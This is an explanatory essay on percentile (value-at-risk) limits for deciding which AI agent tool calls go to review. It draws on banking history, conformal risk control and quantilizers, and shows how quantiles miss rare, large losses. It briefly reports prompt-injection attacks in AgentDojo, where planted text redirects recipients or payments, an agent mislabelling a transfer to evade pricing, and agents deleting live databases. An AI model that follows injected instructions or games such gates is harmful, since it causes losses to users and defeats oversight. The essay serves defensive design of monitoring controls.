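# Percentile limits on the actions of AI agents, and the losses they miss

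## How a loss percentile becomes a limit on an AI agent

A percentile limit on an AI agent is a rule for deciding which of the agent's actions someone should check before they take effect. The rule uses an estimate of how much money an action could lose to find the loss that the action would exceed only, say, 1% of the time. If that loss is above a chosen limit, the action waits for review. Bankers call this figure value at risk, and J.P. Morgan was using it to limit its traders by about 1990. The proposals described below for using it on AI agents date from 2026.

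### Agents, side effects and too few reviewers

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. A tool is a function that the system can call to reach something outside itself, such as a payment service, a company's files or a web browser. With the right tool, for example, an agent can pay a refund rather than only explain how to get one.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 public tools, found that tools that directly modify something, rather than read or analyse data, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein inferred use from downloads, which do not show how often agents called a tool, so the exact shares are uncertain. Most of the modifying tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files, but some execute financial transactions.

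A side effect is a change that an action makes outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion, a sent email or deployed code. Reading a record is not a side effect, and neither is the reasoning before an action. The pricing scheme in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers tool calls with economic, legal or operational consequences, but not internal deliberation. Counting only side effects makes the problem much smaller. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public agent benchmarks in *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), and external effects made up 22% of the tool calls.

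The damage happens in that 22%, because software often cannot undo a side effect. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) gives the examples of refunds, flight bookings and legal emails, which the system running the agent cannot undo alone once the agent has committed them. Stein cites agents in production that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

Older access controls mostly worked without checking each action. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) traces this to assumptions about people. Human users get broad privileges because most act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter the others, and a person can do only limited damage per hour. But an agent acts at machine speed, and consequences do not deter it.

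If a customer-service agent performs 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to approve each one, approving them all would take about 333 hours, a full working day for more than forty people. A second AI system could check the actions faster, but Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people who use it or miss critical failures. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises its customers to sort approvals by risk so that reviewers can focus on the actions where human judgment matters most.

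A gate checks each action before it takes effect and lets it run, blocks it or sends it to review. A gate can follow many kinds of rules, such as a list of forbidden tools. A percentile limit is another such rule, and it uses some basic probability theory.

### Losses, quantiles and the tail

A loss is the money that an action costs the people it affects, written as a positive number. An action that does no harm has a loss of zero. Money is sometimes a poor measure of harm. Mohammadi points out that leaked data, downtime and damaged reputation are hard to convert to a common scale.

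Nobody knows an action's loss in advance, so the gate must use a probability distribution, which gives the possible losses and the chance of each. Suppose a refund by the customer-service agent has a 98% chance of being in order, which loses nothing, and a 2% chance of going to someone who had no claim, which loses $100. The average loss is $2.

A quantile, or percentile, is the value that a quantity stays at or below with a given probability. A loss exceeds its 99th percentile at most 1% of the time. Value at risk, or VaR, is a quantile of the loss distribution over a stated period, when someone uses it as a measure of risk. Write L for the loss and α for the chosen level, such as 0.99. Then

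VaR at level α = the smallest x such that P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

where P(L ≤ x) is the chance that the loss is at or below x. To find the 99% value at risk of the refund, start at x = $0 and move up. The chance of a loss at or below $0 is 98%, which falls short of 99%. It stays at 98% for every x below $100, since no loss lies in between. At $100 it jumps to 100%. The smallest x that satisfies the condition is therefore $100, and that is the refund's 99% value at risk. The jump also explains the awkward wording of the definition. No amount has a chance of exactly 99%, so the formula asks for the smallest one that reaches *at least* 99%.

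Other loss distributions are smoother. In a simulation of agents that buy supplies, Mohammadi let the company recover a varying share of each order, 75% on average. The average loss on a $15,000 order is then $3,750, and the 95% value at risk is 52% of the order, or $7,800. Mohammadi counts only the loss left after refunds, recovery and cancellation within a set period, so a payment that the bank can claw back has a lower value at risk than one that is final.

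The part of a loss distribution that holds the rare, large losses is its tail. A high quantile such as the 99th percentile marks a point far out in the distribution, with only the last 1% of probability beyond it. (Some writers name the measure after that remainder, so that "1% VaR" and "99% VaR" mean the same thing.)

### From an afternoon report to a capital rule

Regulators used loss percentiles before the method was called value-at-risk. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission reset the safety margins that securities firms had to subtract from the value of their holdings. The margins were meant to cover, with 95% confidence, losses during the 30 days it could take to liquidate a troubled firm. In *History of Value-at-Risk*, Holton (2002) counts this as a rudimentary value-at-risk measure.

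In the late 1980s, J.P. Morgan developed a system for measuring risk across the whole bank. Each day the trading units e-mailed in how sensitive their positions were to several hundred market factors. The bank combined these into one portfolio, assumed that its value followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, and calculated, among other things, a one-day 95% value at risk. From 1990 the numbers went into a report for the Treasury meeting held in New York at 4:15 each afternoon, and from there to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone. Clients saw the system in 1993 and asked to buy it, but the bank decided to give the method away. In October 1994 it launched RiskMetrics, which consisted of a technical document and the daily data needed for the calculation, free over the internet. Holton credits RiskMetrics with publicizing value at risk but does not regard it as a technical breakthrough.

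A high number in the afternoon report did not by itself oblige anyone to sell. A trading limit has more force, because a trader who would exceed it must shrink the position or get permission. J.P. Morgan also used value at risk for trading limits, in place of a cumbersome set of limits on notional amounts (the face value of positions). Face value is a crude measure of risk, since a million dollars in short-term government debt can lose far less than a million dollars in options. Of 80 derivatives dealers that answered a survey in 1993, 30% supported their market-risk limits with value at risk and another 10% planned to.

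Bank supervisors then turned value at risk into a capital requirement, which makes a bank hold enough capital to absorb losses but doesn't forbid any particular trade. Under the rules in the Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), a bank with its own model had to compute value at risk every day, at the 99th percentile and for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days. It had to hold capital equal to the previous day's figure or three times the average over the preceding sixty business days, whichever was higher. Banks complained about the tripling, but the committee kept it, partly because real market movements often have fatter tails than the models assume and because the past is not always a good guide to the future.

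The arrangement is still recognisable at JPMorgan Chase. For the quarter to June 30, 2026, the bank disclosed a ten-day, 99% loss figure that averaged $209 million (JPMorgan Chase, 2026). Multiplying that average by roughly three gave a capital requirement of $628 million. For its own daily decisions, the bank uses a one-day figure at a level of about 95%. The same framework therefore gives two figures, each with a level and period chosen for its purpose, and neither is the definitive measure of the bank's risk.

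A percentile limit on an AI agent most closely resembles the trading limit, because it applies before the agent acts and sets aside no money for losses from the actions it allows. But J.P. Morgan applied value at risk to whole portfolios, in which gains on one position offset losses on another, while the gate applies it to a single action, such as a refund or a deletion.

Computer security has its own forerunner from 2004, when JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that access decisions should weigh measured risk openly instead of following fixed permissions. Du and colleagues report that few systems adopted the idea, perhaps because ordinary permissions worked well enough while the users were human.

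### What the gate does with the number

When the agent proposes a tool call, the gate holds it and classifies the action before it reaches the outside world. Chen uses seven classes, which run from reading data, through reversible and irreversible changes and small and large payments, to commitments that bind a third party. The class comes from the tool's specification, never from the agent's own description. Mohammadi takes the same precaution, since an agent under an attacker's control could label a non-refundable transfer as refundable to get a lower price. A trusted registry assigns the type instead, and it charges any action it cannot identify at the rate of the most expensive type that fits.

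Next the gate needs a loss distribution for the action. Mohammadi would start with a cautious bound written into the tool's specification, adjust it by replaying past runs and stress cases, and later audit it against receipts that show how much money actually came back. Estimating this distribution is by far the hardest step. A bank can look up how prices moved on each day of the past year, but a company whose agent has never wrongly deleted a batch of accounts has no comparable record of what such a mistake costs. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, argue that this difficulty is inherent in delegation, because the user must hand over access to funds, code or credentials before anyone can verify the result, and the total possible loss is then hard to bound in advance.

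Once the distribution exists, the gate reads off the quantile and compares it with the limit. If the quantile is at or below the limit, the action runs. Otherwise, the gate blocks or escalates it. Mohammadi instead adds the quantile to a running budget that many agents share.

An escalated action does not have to go to a human. *AgentTrust* (2026), a system that intercepts agents' tool calls, returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review, and sends reviews to either a person or a secondary policy. The action executes only if the verdict is allow or warn. Chen also allows replacing the action with a harmless version. A database change becomes a dry run that records what would have changed, and a large refund becomes a draft that waits for a human signature. The system also needs a rule for when no reviewer answers. AWS lists approval steps without a time limit as a common mistake, because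 an unanswered request stalls the agent indefinitely.

A limit based on likely loss has the same advantage over a face-value cap that J.P. Morgan wanted. A cancelled draft order may have the same face value as a signed long-term contract, but very little of it is at risk. In Mohammadi's simulation, a gate that counted each type of purchase by the loss likely to remain let through 1.8 times as much purchase value as a face-value cap. This advantage depended on correct loss estimates, and it fell to 1.2 times as the types of purchase became more alike.

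If the customer-service agent has a limit of $50 at the 99% level, every refund of the kind described above goes to review, because each has a value at risk of $100. Yet 98% of those refunds would have lost nothing. If the limit is $500, all of them run unchecked. The gate cannot separate the 2% that lose money from the rest, because all these refunds have the same loss distribution and therefore the same quantile.

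Mohammadi chose value at risk, a quantile of the loss distribution, because operators know it and simulating it takes little compute, but concedes that the study does not show it to be the right measure. An obvious alternative is expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1%, or another stated share, of cases. The same customer-service agent can also delete accounts in bulk, and each such deletion has a 0.5% chance of losing $1,000,000. A reviewer with time for only a few of the day's 10,000 actions would surely want to see the deletions before the refunds. But a cutoff at the 99th percentile may be a poor rule for choosing what to review, because the 99th percentile does not reflect a loss with only a 0.5% chance of occurring.

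## Three things a percentile cutoff can measure

A company that sets its gate "at the 99th percentile" could mean any of three things. The percentile could be a quantile of the money that one action might lose, which limits the chance that an allowed action loses more than a set sum. It could be a rank that picks out the riskiest 1% of the day's actions, which limits how many actions people review. Or it could be a threshold that kept harm to 1% in past runs, which limits how often harm gets through on average. A gate can meet any one of these limits and fail the other two.

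### A quantile of the loss from one action

Suppose the customer-service agent has a limit of $500 at the 99% level. If its loss distributions are right, each action that the gate allows has at most a 1% chance of losing more than $500. If the gate allows 10,000 actions a day, an average of up to 100 of them could each lose more than $500.

The limit does not keep the number of reviews constant. If refunds became ten times as large, the value at risk of each would rise from $100 to $1,000, and every refund would go to review. The limit does not keep the average loss constant either. If refunds stayed at $100 but a fault in the agent raised the share of wrong ones from 2% to 20%, the average loss would rise from $2 to $20. The value at risk would still be $100, so the gate would still let every refund through.

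All of this depends on a loss distribution for the particular action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* lists three possible sources: a sandbox simulator, a causal model of how the action changes its surroundings, and statistical estimates from logged runs. Each has to predict what would follow if the agent took this action and then carried on as usual. The paper also subtracts the risk of a fixed harmless alternative, such as saving an email as a draft, so that the gate counts only the risk the action adds. Calculating this exactly for every action would take too long, so the gate would use a conservative upper bound.

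### A rank among the day's actions

Ranking needs much less information. A scoring system gives riskier actions higher scores, and the top 1% go to review. If there are 10,000 actions a day, one person can review the top 100 in about three hours and twenty minutes, at two minutes each.

The scores don't have to be dollars or probabilities. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) study this rule for reviewing language models' answers and point out that only the order of the scores matters. Any rescaling that keeps the order selects the same items. If every action becomes ten times more dangerous and every score rises tenfold, the reviewers see the same 100 actions as before, and the other 9,900 run at ten times the risk.

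Gulati and Wunder also prove a simple identity for the errors that remain:

error rate among unreviewed items = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of items reviewed)

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, and 60 of these are in the top 100, which are reviewed. Review catches 30% of the harmful actions, and the 140 it misses make up 1.4% of the 9,900 unreviewed actions. If 2,000 actions were harmful instead, the reviewers' workload would still be 100 actions. Even a perfect ranking could then catch only 100 of the harmful actions, leaving 1,900 among the 9,900 unreviewed ones, or 19%.

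A better score catches more errors for the same amount of review. Gulati and Wunder had three open models solve mathematics problems from two benchmarks, then ranked the answers for review by two scores. One was the model's own probability that its answer was correct, and the other came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations. When 5% of answers were reviewed, the probe caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors. In one case the two scores were about equally good over the whole ranking, but the probe caught 9.3 points more at 5% review. A company should therefore test a score at the share of actions it can review.

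*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the riskiest item is not always the one most worth a reviewer's time, because some errors are easier for a reviewer to correct than others.

A live gate that must decide on an action at nine in the morning can't rank it against the whole day's actions, because most of them haven't happened yet. It has to take its cutoff from earlier scores. If the cutoff is yesterday's 99th percentile, reviewers get about 100 actions today only if today's scores resemble yesterday's. If all scores rise tenfold overnight, reviewers get far more than 100 until someone recomputes the cutoff from the new scores, which brings the number back to about 100.

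RATION, the access-control system by Du and colleagues, also bases its cutoffs on past data, but it uses whole runs of an agent. For each type of task, it records how many tool calls harmless past runs made, how many of those calls changed data or contacted a third party, and how much text the model processed. It sets a limit at the 95th percentile of each quantity. When a run would pass a limit, the system holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider and multiplies that limit by 1.5. If new runs resemble the old ones, each limit interrupts about 5% of harmless runs, and the three together interrupt at most 15%. The percentile thus controls the rate of false alarms. None of the three quantities is a loss, so experiments are needed to find out how much harm the limits prevent. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the full system, which also enforces fixed rules such as permitted email recipients,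 cut the success rate of attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%.

### A threshold calibrated on past runs

Conformal calibration uses scores from past cases to set a threshold that guarantees a maximum error rate if new cases resemble the old ones. For example, the cutoff might be the highest score among 99 past cases. If the next case comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the cutoff. This holds for any distribution of scores.

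Conformal prediction controls how often a score passes a cutoff. A newer version, conformal risk control, limits the average of a loss that someone has defined. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide when a language model may answer alone and when it must defer to a more cautious model or a human.

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, apply it to agents that use tools. Their gate scores each proposed action between 0 and 1 by adding fixed weights. For example, sending something outside the organisation adds 0.25, and a visible link from that action back to an earlier reading of private data adds another 0.52. The action runs if its score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise the gate stops the agent and hands control to a human or a sandbox.

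To choose the threshold, Yu and colleagues start with logged episodes, each a complete run of an agent with no gate in place. For every candidate threshold they replay each episode up to the first action that the gate would have refused. They then check whether any harm on a predefined list, such as a data leak or a payment ordered by an attacker, had already occurred by that point. If so, the episode has a loss of 1, and otherwise 0. A higher threshold lets episodes run longer, so it can only add losses. With n episodes, they choose the largest threshold that satisfies

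(1 + sum of the n losses) / (n + 1) ≤ risk budget

The largest cutoff that stays within the risk budget is best because it lets the agent do the most work. The experiment used 492 logged episodes. With a risk budget of 5%, up to 23 of them may contain harm, since (23 + 1)/(492 + 1) is just under 5% and (24 + 1)/(492 + 1) is just over.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen episode as a full loss. The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the 492 old episodes and the new one are interchangeable, any of the 493 is equally likely to have been the new one. Each can take that role in turn, with the threshold set from the other 492. Because each calculation already counts the missing episode as a full loss, the losses of the 493 episodes in that role total at most 493 times 5%. The expected loss of the real new episode is the average of these losses, so it is at most 5%.

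This result assumes that the losses have a known maximum, here 1, and that the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration episodes and the new one is equally likely. The scoring rule and the list of harms must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration episodes. The budget must be at least 1/(n + 1), because the numerator is never below 1. A company with 50 logged episodes therefore cannot get a 1% guarantee from this formula, although it can always stop every action.

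Exchangeability is the hardest of these to maintain. Replaying old logs shows what would have happened only if the gate does nothing until it stops the agent. As Yu and colleagues note, a gate that warns the agent or asks it to try again may change what the agent does next, and the logs do not contain that behaviour.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks and some of the material it reads contains instructions planted by an attacker. They logged 984 episodes for each of two small models and randomly split them into calibration and test halves 200 times. The average loss in the test halves stayed below the budget. At strict budgets, the gate kept the loss that low by stopping almost every episode, especially with one of the models.

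The choice of what to count as one case matters a great deal. Yu and colleagues also calibrated a gate on the harm per executed step. Harmless steps lower this rate, so one harmful action in a run of 50 counts as only 2%. The rate stayed within its budget, but at three of the four settings they display, the share of episodes with harm was the same as with no gate, 13.3% at two of them and 22.5% at the third.

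The size of a loss matters too, but recording each loss as 0 or 1 leaves it out, so a wrong refund of $100 and a deletion that costs $1,000,000 each count once. Conformal risk control can use dollars, and researchers have extended it to expected shortfall, but large losses then require a lot of data. In the general formula that Overman and Bayati give, the extra 1 becomes the largest possible loss. If that is $1,000,000 and the company will accept an average loss of $100 per episode, the correction alone exceeds $100 when there are fewer than 9,999 logged episodes. At 9,999 it equals $100, so the company can meet its limit only if none of those episodes had any loss.

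### How an average hides a rare class

Suppose 50 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are bulk deletions. A budget of 1% harmful actions allows 100 a day. The agent could get all 50 deletions wrong and still be within budget, as long as no more than 50 of its other actions, such as refunds, were harmful.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect inside single tool calls. A call has several fields, such as the account and amount of a payment or the recipient and body of an email. Text from a webpage may properly influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient. Rahman and colleagues took recorded runs of six models on AgentDojo, all under attack, and gave each field a role, such as "target" for recipients and payment accounts. A field counts as violated if untrusted text changed it against the user's intent. The gate scores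 each field for signs of such influence and allows it if the score is at or below a threshold.

They then split the records 20 times into calibration and test sets and compared two ways of holding violations to 1%. The first used one threshold for all fields, with four formulas for combining the fields' losses into a loss for the whole call. With a plain average, between 1.1% and 5.0% of target fields were both violated and allowed, depending on the model. With the worst formula, the share reached 21.2%. The second way calibrated a separate threshold for each role, which kept the share between 0.0% and 0.3%.

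Target fields made up about 12% of all fields. Among 1,000 fields, a 1% budget permits ten violations, and if all ten fall on the 120 targets, the rate there is about 8%. In general, the rate in a class can reach the overall budget divided by the class's share of cases. More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues construct two situations with identical scores and average losses, but all the violations are in email bodies in one and in targets in the other. A gate that uses only scores and averages must behave the same way in both. To guarantee 1% on the targets, it would have to cut the overall budget to 0.12% and block far more harmless work. On a second benchmark, with a 10% budget, a single threshold kept violations to 2.9% of all fields but let through every attacked target field.

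With separate thresholds, the agents completed only 9.4% to 14.9% of their tasks in the main comparison, against 23.6% to 34.3% with one threshold and a plain average. These figures come from a score calculated using the attacker's text, which no real gate has. With a score that a company could use, protection was about as good, and the agents completed 9.9% of tasks on average when the gate rejected suspicious calls, compared with 35.1% when there was no defence. Putting the trusted value back into the suspicious field, where one was available, raised this to 25.2%. All of these are estimates from recorded runs, so they leave out tasks an agent might have completed by trying another way after a refusal.

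Dividing the cases into classes can also leave too few cases in a class, starting with the rarest. By the formula above, a 1% budget needs at least 99 past cases in the class. The calibration sets held between 0 and 22 passwords and other credentials, so Rahman and colleagues had to pool them with targets and commands. The pool met its 1% budget and no credential was violated in the tests, but the guarantee covers only the pool's average, which can hide violations among credentials just as the overall average hid those among targets. A company's worst actions are probably also among its rarest, so I expect companies will usually have too few past cases of them as well.

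The guarantee also weakens when new cases differ from old ones. For a loss between 0 and 1, Rahman and colleagues show that the expected loss can exceed the budget by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new cases, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. With a distance of 0.05, a 1% guarantee becomes a 6% one. Recalibrating on fresh labelled cases restores the original figure as long as those cases remain typical.

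Instead of using fixed classes, a system can compare each new case with its nearest neighbours. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, had three language models debate multiple-choice questions. For each new question, their system finds the past debates that look most similar, by measures such as how strongly the models favoured the leading answer, and calculates how often that answer was right. It subtracts a margin for the small sample and another for the differences between neighbours. It acts only if the result is high enough, and otherwise leaves the question to a human. A good record on easy questions therefore cannot justify a guess on a hard one. However, the method relies on a stronger assumption, that reliability does not change too abruptly between similar cases, and the system must measure similarity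 well. It would still fail if deletions looked like refunds on the chosen measures.

Wang and colleagues also show that how strict a budget is depends on the task. Allowing wrong answers on 10% of questions is generous on a benchmark where the models end up wrong about 5% of the time, but strict on one where they are wrong about 34%.

### Quantilizers choose actions instead of checking them

A quantilizer also uses a top fraction, but to choose an agent's actions, without a reviewer. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal. Quantilizers address the risk that an agent which always takes the action with the highest expected value will find an extreme one that its designers never thought to forbid. For example, an agent told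 to make money on the stock market might cause a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take in the same position, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks these actions by how well they serve the goal and draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative weights. If q is 10%, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was for the human, and the rest are never chosen. Since no action becomes more than ten times as likely, the expected harm is at most ten times the human's. In general, the limit is 1/q times the human's expected harm. If human clerks lose the company $2 per action on average, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of their actions loses at most 100 times as much, or $200 per action, on average.

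This bound holds even if nobody estimates the harm of any action or knows which actions are harmful. It also covers the average harm, so a rare loss of $1,000,000 counts at its full size. A gate based on a loss quantile has neither property. But the quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, and a factor of 100 is a weak limit if the humans' mistakes are very harmful.

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where one choice follows another. This can happen because the factor multiplies with each action. If a disaster requires two unusual actions in a row, and the agent draws each from the top 10%, the disaster can be 100 times as likely as it was for the human, or 1,000 times if it requires three.

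## Why a quantile ignores the size of the losses beyond it

A bulk deletion has a 0.5% chance of losing $1,000,000 and a 99.5% chance of losing nothing. Its 99% value at risk is $0 because the chance of losing nothing exceeds 99%. A refund has a higher 99% value at risk, $100, even though its average loss is $2, compared with $5,000 for a bulk deletion.

With a limit of $50, the gate sends every refund to review and lets every deletion run. Suppose the agent's 10,000 daily actions are 9,950 refunds and 50 deletions. The refunds have an expected loss of $19,900 a day and the deletions $250,000, or 93% of the total. At two minutes per action, reviewing the refunds would take about 332 hours, while reviewing all 50 deletions would take an hour and forty minutes.

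If each deletion could cost $1 billion instead of $1 million, its average loss would rise to $5 million, but its value at risk would still be $0. A small change in probability, however, can change the value at risk a lot. If the chance of losing $1 million rises from 1% to 1.1%, the average loss rises from $10,000 to $11,000, but the value at risk jumps from $0 to $1 million.

A quantile does not change, however large the losses beyond it become. This property is called tail blindness, and it is a familiar complaint in finance. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) lists it as one of the two most important criticisms of value at risk. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), which applies value at risk to harms from AI, also mentions it.

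### The argument, premise by premise

The case against a quantile gate has three premises:

1. The gate reviews an action only when the quantile of its loss passes the limit.
2. The quantile does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are.
3. Much of the expected harm lies in those losses.

The gate can therefore miss much of the expected harm. It does not always do so, because an action with rare, disastrous losses may also have frequent small ones that bring it to a reviewer's attention. If deletions also had a 3% chance of wasting $60 of staff time, their value at risk would be $60, and a $50 limit would send them all to review. The $60 loss would trigger the review regardless of the possible $1,000,000 loss.

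Premise 2 follows from the definition. If we replace every loss above the value at risk, q, with any other amount above q, the chance of a loss at or below q stays the same, as does the chance of a loss at or below any smaller amount. So q is still the smallest x that satisfies the condition. Better data or a better model can't change this, because the proof already assumes that the gate uses the exact loss distribution.

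A badly estimated quantile can lead to better decisions than a correct one. Suppose the gate assumed that losses follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, as J.P. Morgan's early system did, and calculated the 99th percentile from the average and the standard deviation (a measure of spread). It would get about $35 for the refund and $169,000 for the deletion. A $50 limit would then allow the refunds and block the deletions, which is what the company wants. But $35 is not the refund's 99th percentile, since refunds lose more than that 2% of the time. The wrong model helps only because the standard deviation depends on the size of the rare loss.

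Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, give a formal test for tail blindness. If a position has some chance of a loss, a risk measure should treat a large enough multiple of it as unacceptable. They do not require the measure to reject every position that might lose money, because a bank that had to rule out insolvency altogether would become prohibitively expensive for its customers. Value at risk fails this test even for what they call pure losses, which are positions that can lose money but never gain any. The losses of an agent's actions, as defined here, are all of this kind. Value at risk does pass when a loss is certain and only its size is in doubt, but few companies would need a gate to detect such a loss.

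A gate does not have to use a quantile as its measure of risk. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* uses the entropic risk measure as its reference:

risk = (1/γ) × log of the average of exp(γ × loss)

Here γ is a positive number that sets how heavily large losses count. If losses are in dollars and γ is, for example, one millionth, the refund scores $2 and the deletion about $8,560. If the deletion could lose $1 billion, it would score about $995 million. The same paper allows the gate to use a quantile as its cautious upper bound on the risk an action adds, but the underlying score still depends on the size of the worst losses.

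The paper also proves that an irreversible action which could cause extra harm always carries a higher charge than its harmless substitute. The proof assumes that the risk measure rises whenever a loss grows in at least one possible outcome and shrinks in none. A quantile does not meet this condition. For example, deleting data and only logging the proposed deletion both have a value at risk of $0 at the 99% level, so a gate that charged the difference between them would charge nothing for the power to delete.

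Whether premise 3 holds depends on the losses. It is false for the refunds, which can never lose more than $100. It would matter little if losses followed a normal distribution centred on zero, because the average loss beyond the 99th percentile would then be only about 15% larger than the percentile itself. Anyone who knew the percentile would know roughly how large the losses beyond it were. For the deletion, however, the whole expected loss lies beyond the 99th percentile. We need evidence about how heavy the tails of real agents' losses are to know which of these cases they resemble.

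A company can also reduce the possible losses, for example by keeping backups so that a mistaken deletion is easy to reverse, or by capping the number of accounts that one call can delete. Or it can make premise 1 false by adding a rule that sends some actions to review regardless of their quantile. Estimating the quantile more accurately would not help.

### Raising the level

Raising the level from 99% to 99.9% solves the problem for these two actions. The deletion's chance of losing nothing is 99.5%, which is below 99.9%, so its value at risk at the higher level is $1,000,000. With a limit of $500, the gate would then let the refunds run and send the deletions to review.

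Suppose the agent can also change who has access to the customer database, and each change has a 0.05% chance of losing $1,000,000. The average loss is $500, 250 times the average loss from a refund. But the chance of losing nothing is 99.95%, so the value at risk is $0 even at the 99.9% level.

| Action | Chance of loss | Loss | Average loss | 99% value at risk | 99.9% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
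| Refund | 2% | $100 | $2 | $100 | $100 |
| Deletion | 0.5% | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Deletion, loss a thousand times larger | 0.5% | $1,000,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000,000 |
| Access change | 0.05% | $1,000,000 | $500 | $0 | $0 |

A level of 99.99% would catch the access change but miss any harm with a chance of 0.01% or less. In general, if an action loses an amount M with probability p and otherwise nothing, its value at risk at level α is zero whenever p is at most 1 − α. Its average loss is p × M, which grows without limit as M grows. So at any level below 100%, the gate scores a sufficiently rare harm as zero, however large the loss.

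At 100% the quantile becomes the largest possible loss, however unlikely that loss is. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1,000,000 would score the same as the deletion's one-in-200 chance, and reviewers would again have to check almost everything.

A company also takes longer to discover the rarer harms. With 50 deletions a day, it would lose $1,000,000 about once every four days, and someone would surely change the rule within the week. With 50 access changes a day, the first disaster would happen after about 40 days on average, and by then the company might trust the gate.

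Higher levels also need more data. Among 1,000 past cases, about ten lie beyond the 99th percentile and only one beyond the 99.9th. Jorion (1996) pointed out in *Risk2* that value-at-risk figures are subject to sampling error, and the error matters more the fewer cases there are. For the access change, there is a 61% chance that 1,000 past cases include no disaster. If they include none, a company that estimated the loss from those cases alone would get $0 at every level, including 100%. Raising the level therefore helps only if the company already has some idea, from outside its own records, of how rare its worst harms are.

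### Taleb, Jorion and the bankers

Bankers have argued about this since the 1990s. In 1997 Nassim Taleb, an options trader, debated value at risk with Philippe Jorion, who had written a book on it. By Taleb's account, they agreed on many core points and disagreed mainly about what to do. Jorion wanted to supplement value at risk with other methods, while Taleb wanted to suspend it as "potentially dangerous malpractice" (Taleb, 1997, *Against Value-at-Risk*).

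Much of Taleb's case concerned estimation, which is a separate problem from tail blindness. He thought the available methods could not measure the probability of rare events, and that a precise figure hid this. Markets had repeatedly moved by 7 to 30 standard deviations, which the models implied should practically never happen. He wrote that value at risk would be "a wonderful measurement" if the models were good and their parameters known. The deletion shows that this concedes too much, because its loss distribution is known exactly and its 99% value at risk is still useless for deciding whether to review it.

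Some risk managers defended value at risk because it worked on average, and Taleb replied that the purpose of risk management is survival. He cited a Chicago legend about a trader who made $8 million in eight years and lost $80 million in eight minutes. Eight years contain about 2,000 trading days, so one such day in that period is a frequency of about 0.05%, the same as a disaster in the access-change example. Even a correct one-day value at risk would have missed the loss at both the 99% and 99.9% levels.

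Taleb preferred a list of crisis scenarios that gave the loss from each but no probabilities. A trading desk might report that it would lose $150,000 if two securities fell to certain prices. An equivalent for an agent would be "if this deletion hits live accounts and the backup fails, we lose $1,000,000". This shows the size of the loss, which a quantile may not do. However, a list without probabilities is not enough to rank 10,000 actions, and someone must think of each scenario first.

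Jorion, who had called value at risk "an indispensable tool" despite its sampling error, thought that the process of calculating it might matter as much as the result. To produce the number, a bank has to find out what it holds, confront its exposures and set up a proper risk-management function. The same would be true of a company that had to list everything its agents can do and estimate the loss each action might cause. It might well discover the deletion problem along the way, without needing the quantile.

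The financial crisis revived the dispute. In 2008 David Einhorn, founder of the hedge fund Greenlight Capital, called value at risk "relatively useless as a risk-management tool" and possibly catastrophic when it gives senior managers and regulators a false sense of security. He compared it to an air bag that always works "except when you have a car accident" (Nocera, 2009, *Risk Mismanagement*). A bet on seven coin flips illustrates the complaint. The bettor loses $12,700 if all seven come up heads and wins $100 otherwise. The chance of seven heads is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%, so the 99% value at risk shows no loss. The average gain is zero, but the value at risk makes the bet look like a sure profit.

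Bank supervisors came to accept this criticism. In its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012), the Basel Committee proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall in the capital rules, partly because value at risk could not capture "tail risk". In a 2013 paper with the same title, the committee also criticized the ten-day figure for inadequately capturing credit risk and the risk that markets become illiquid, and for encouraging banks to take on tail risk. The committee's earlier rule of tripling banks' figures gives some protection to a whole portfolio, which nearly always has a value at risk above zero, but it would not help with the deletion, because tripling a value at risk of $0 leaves it at $0.

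### What the defenders said it was for

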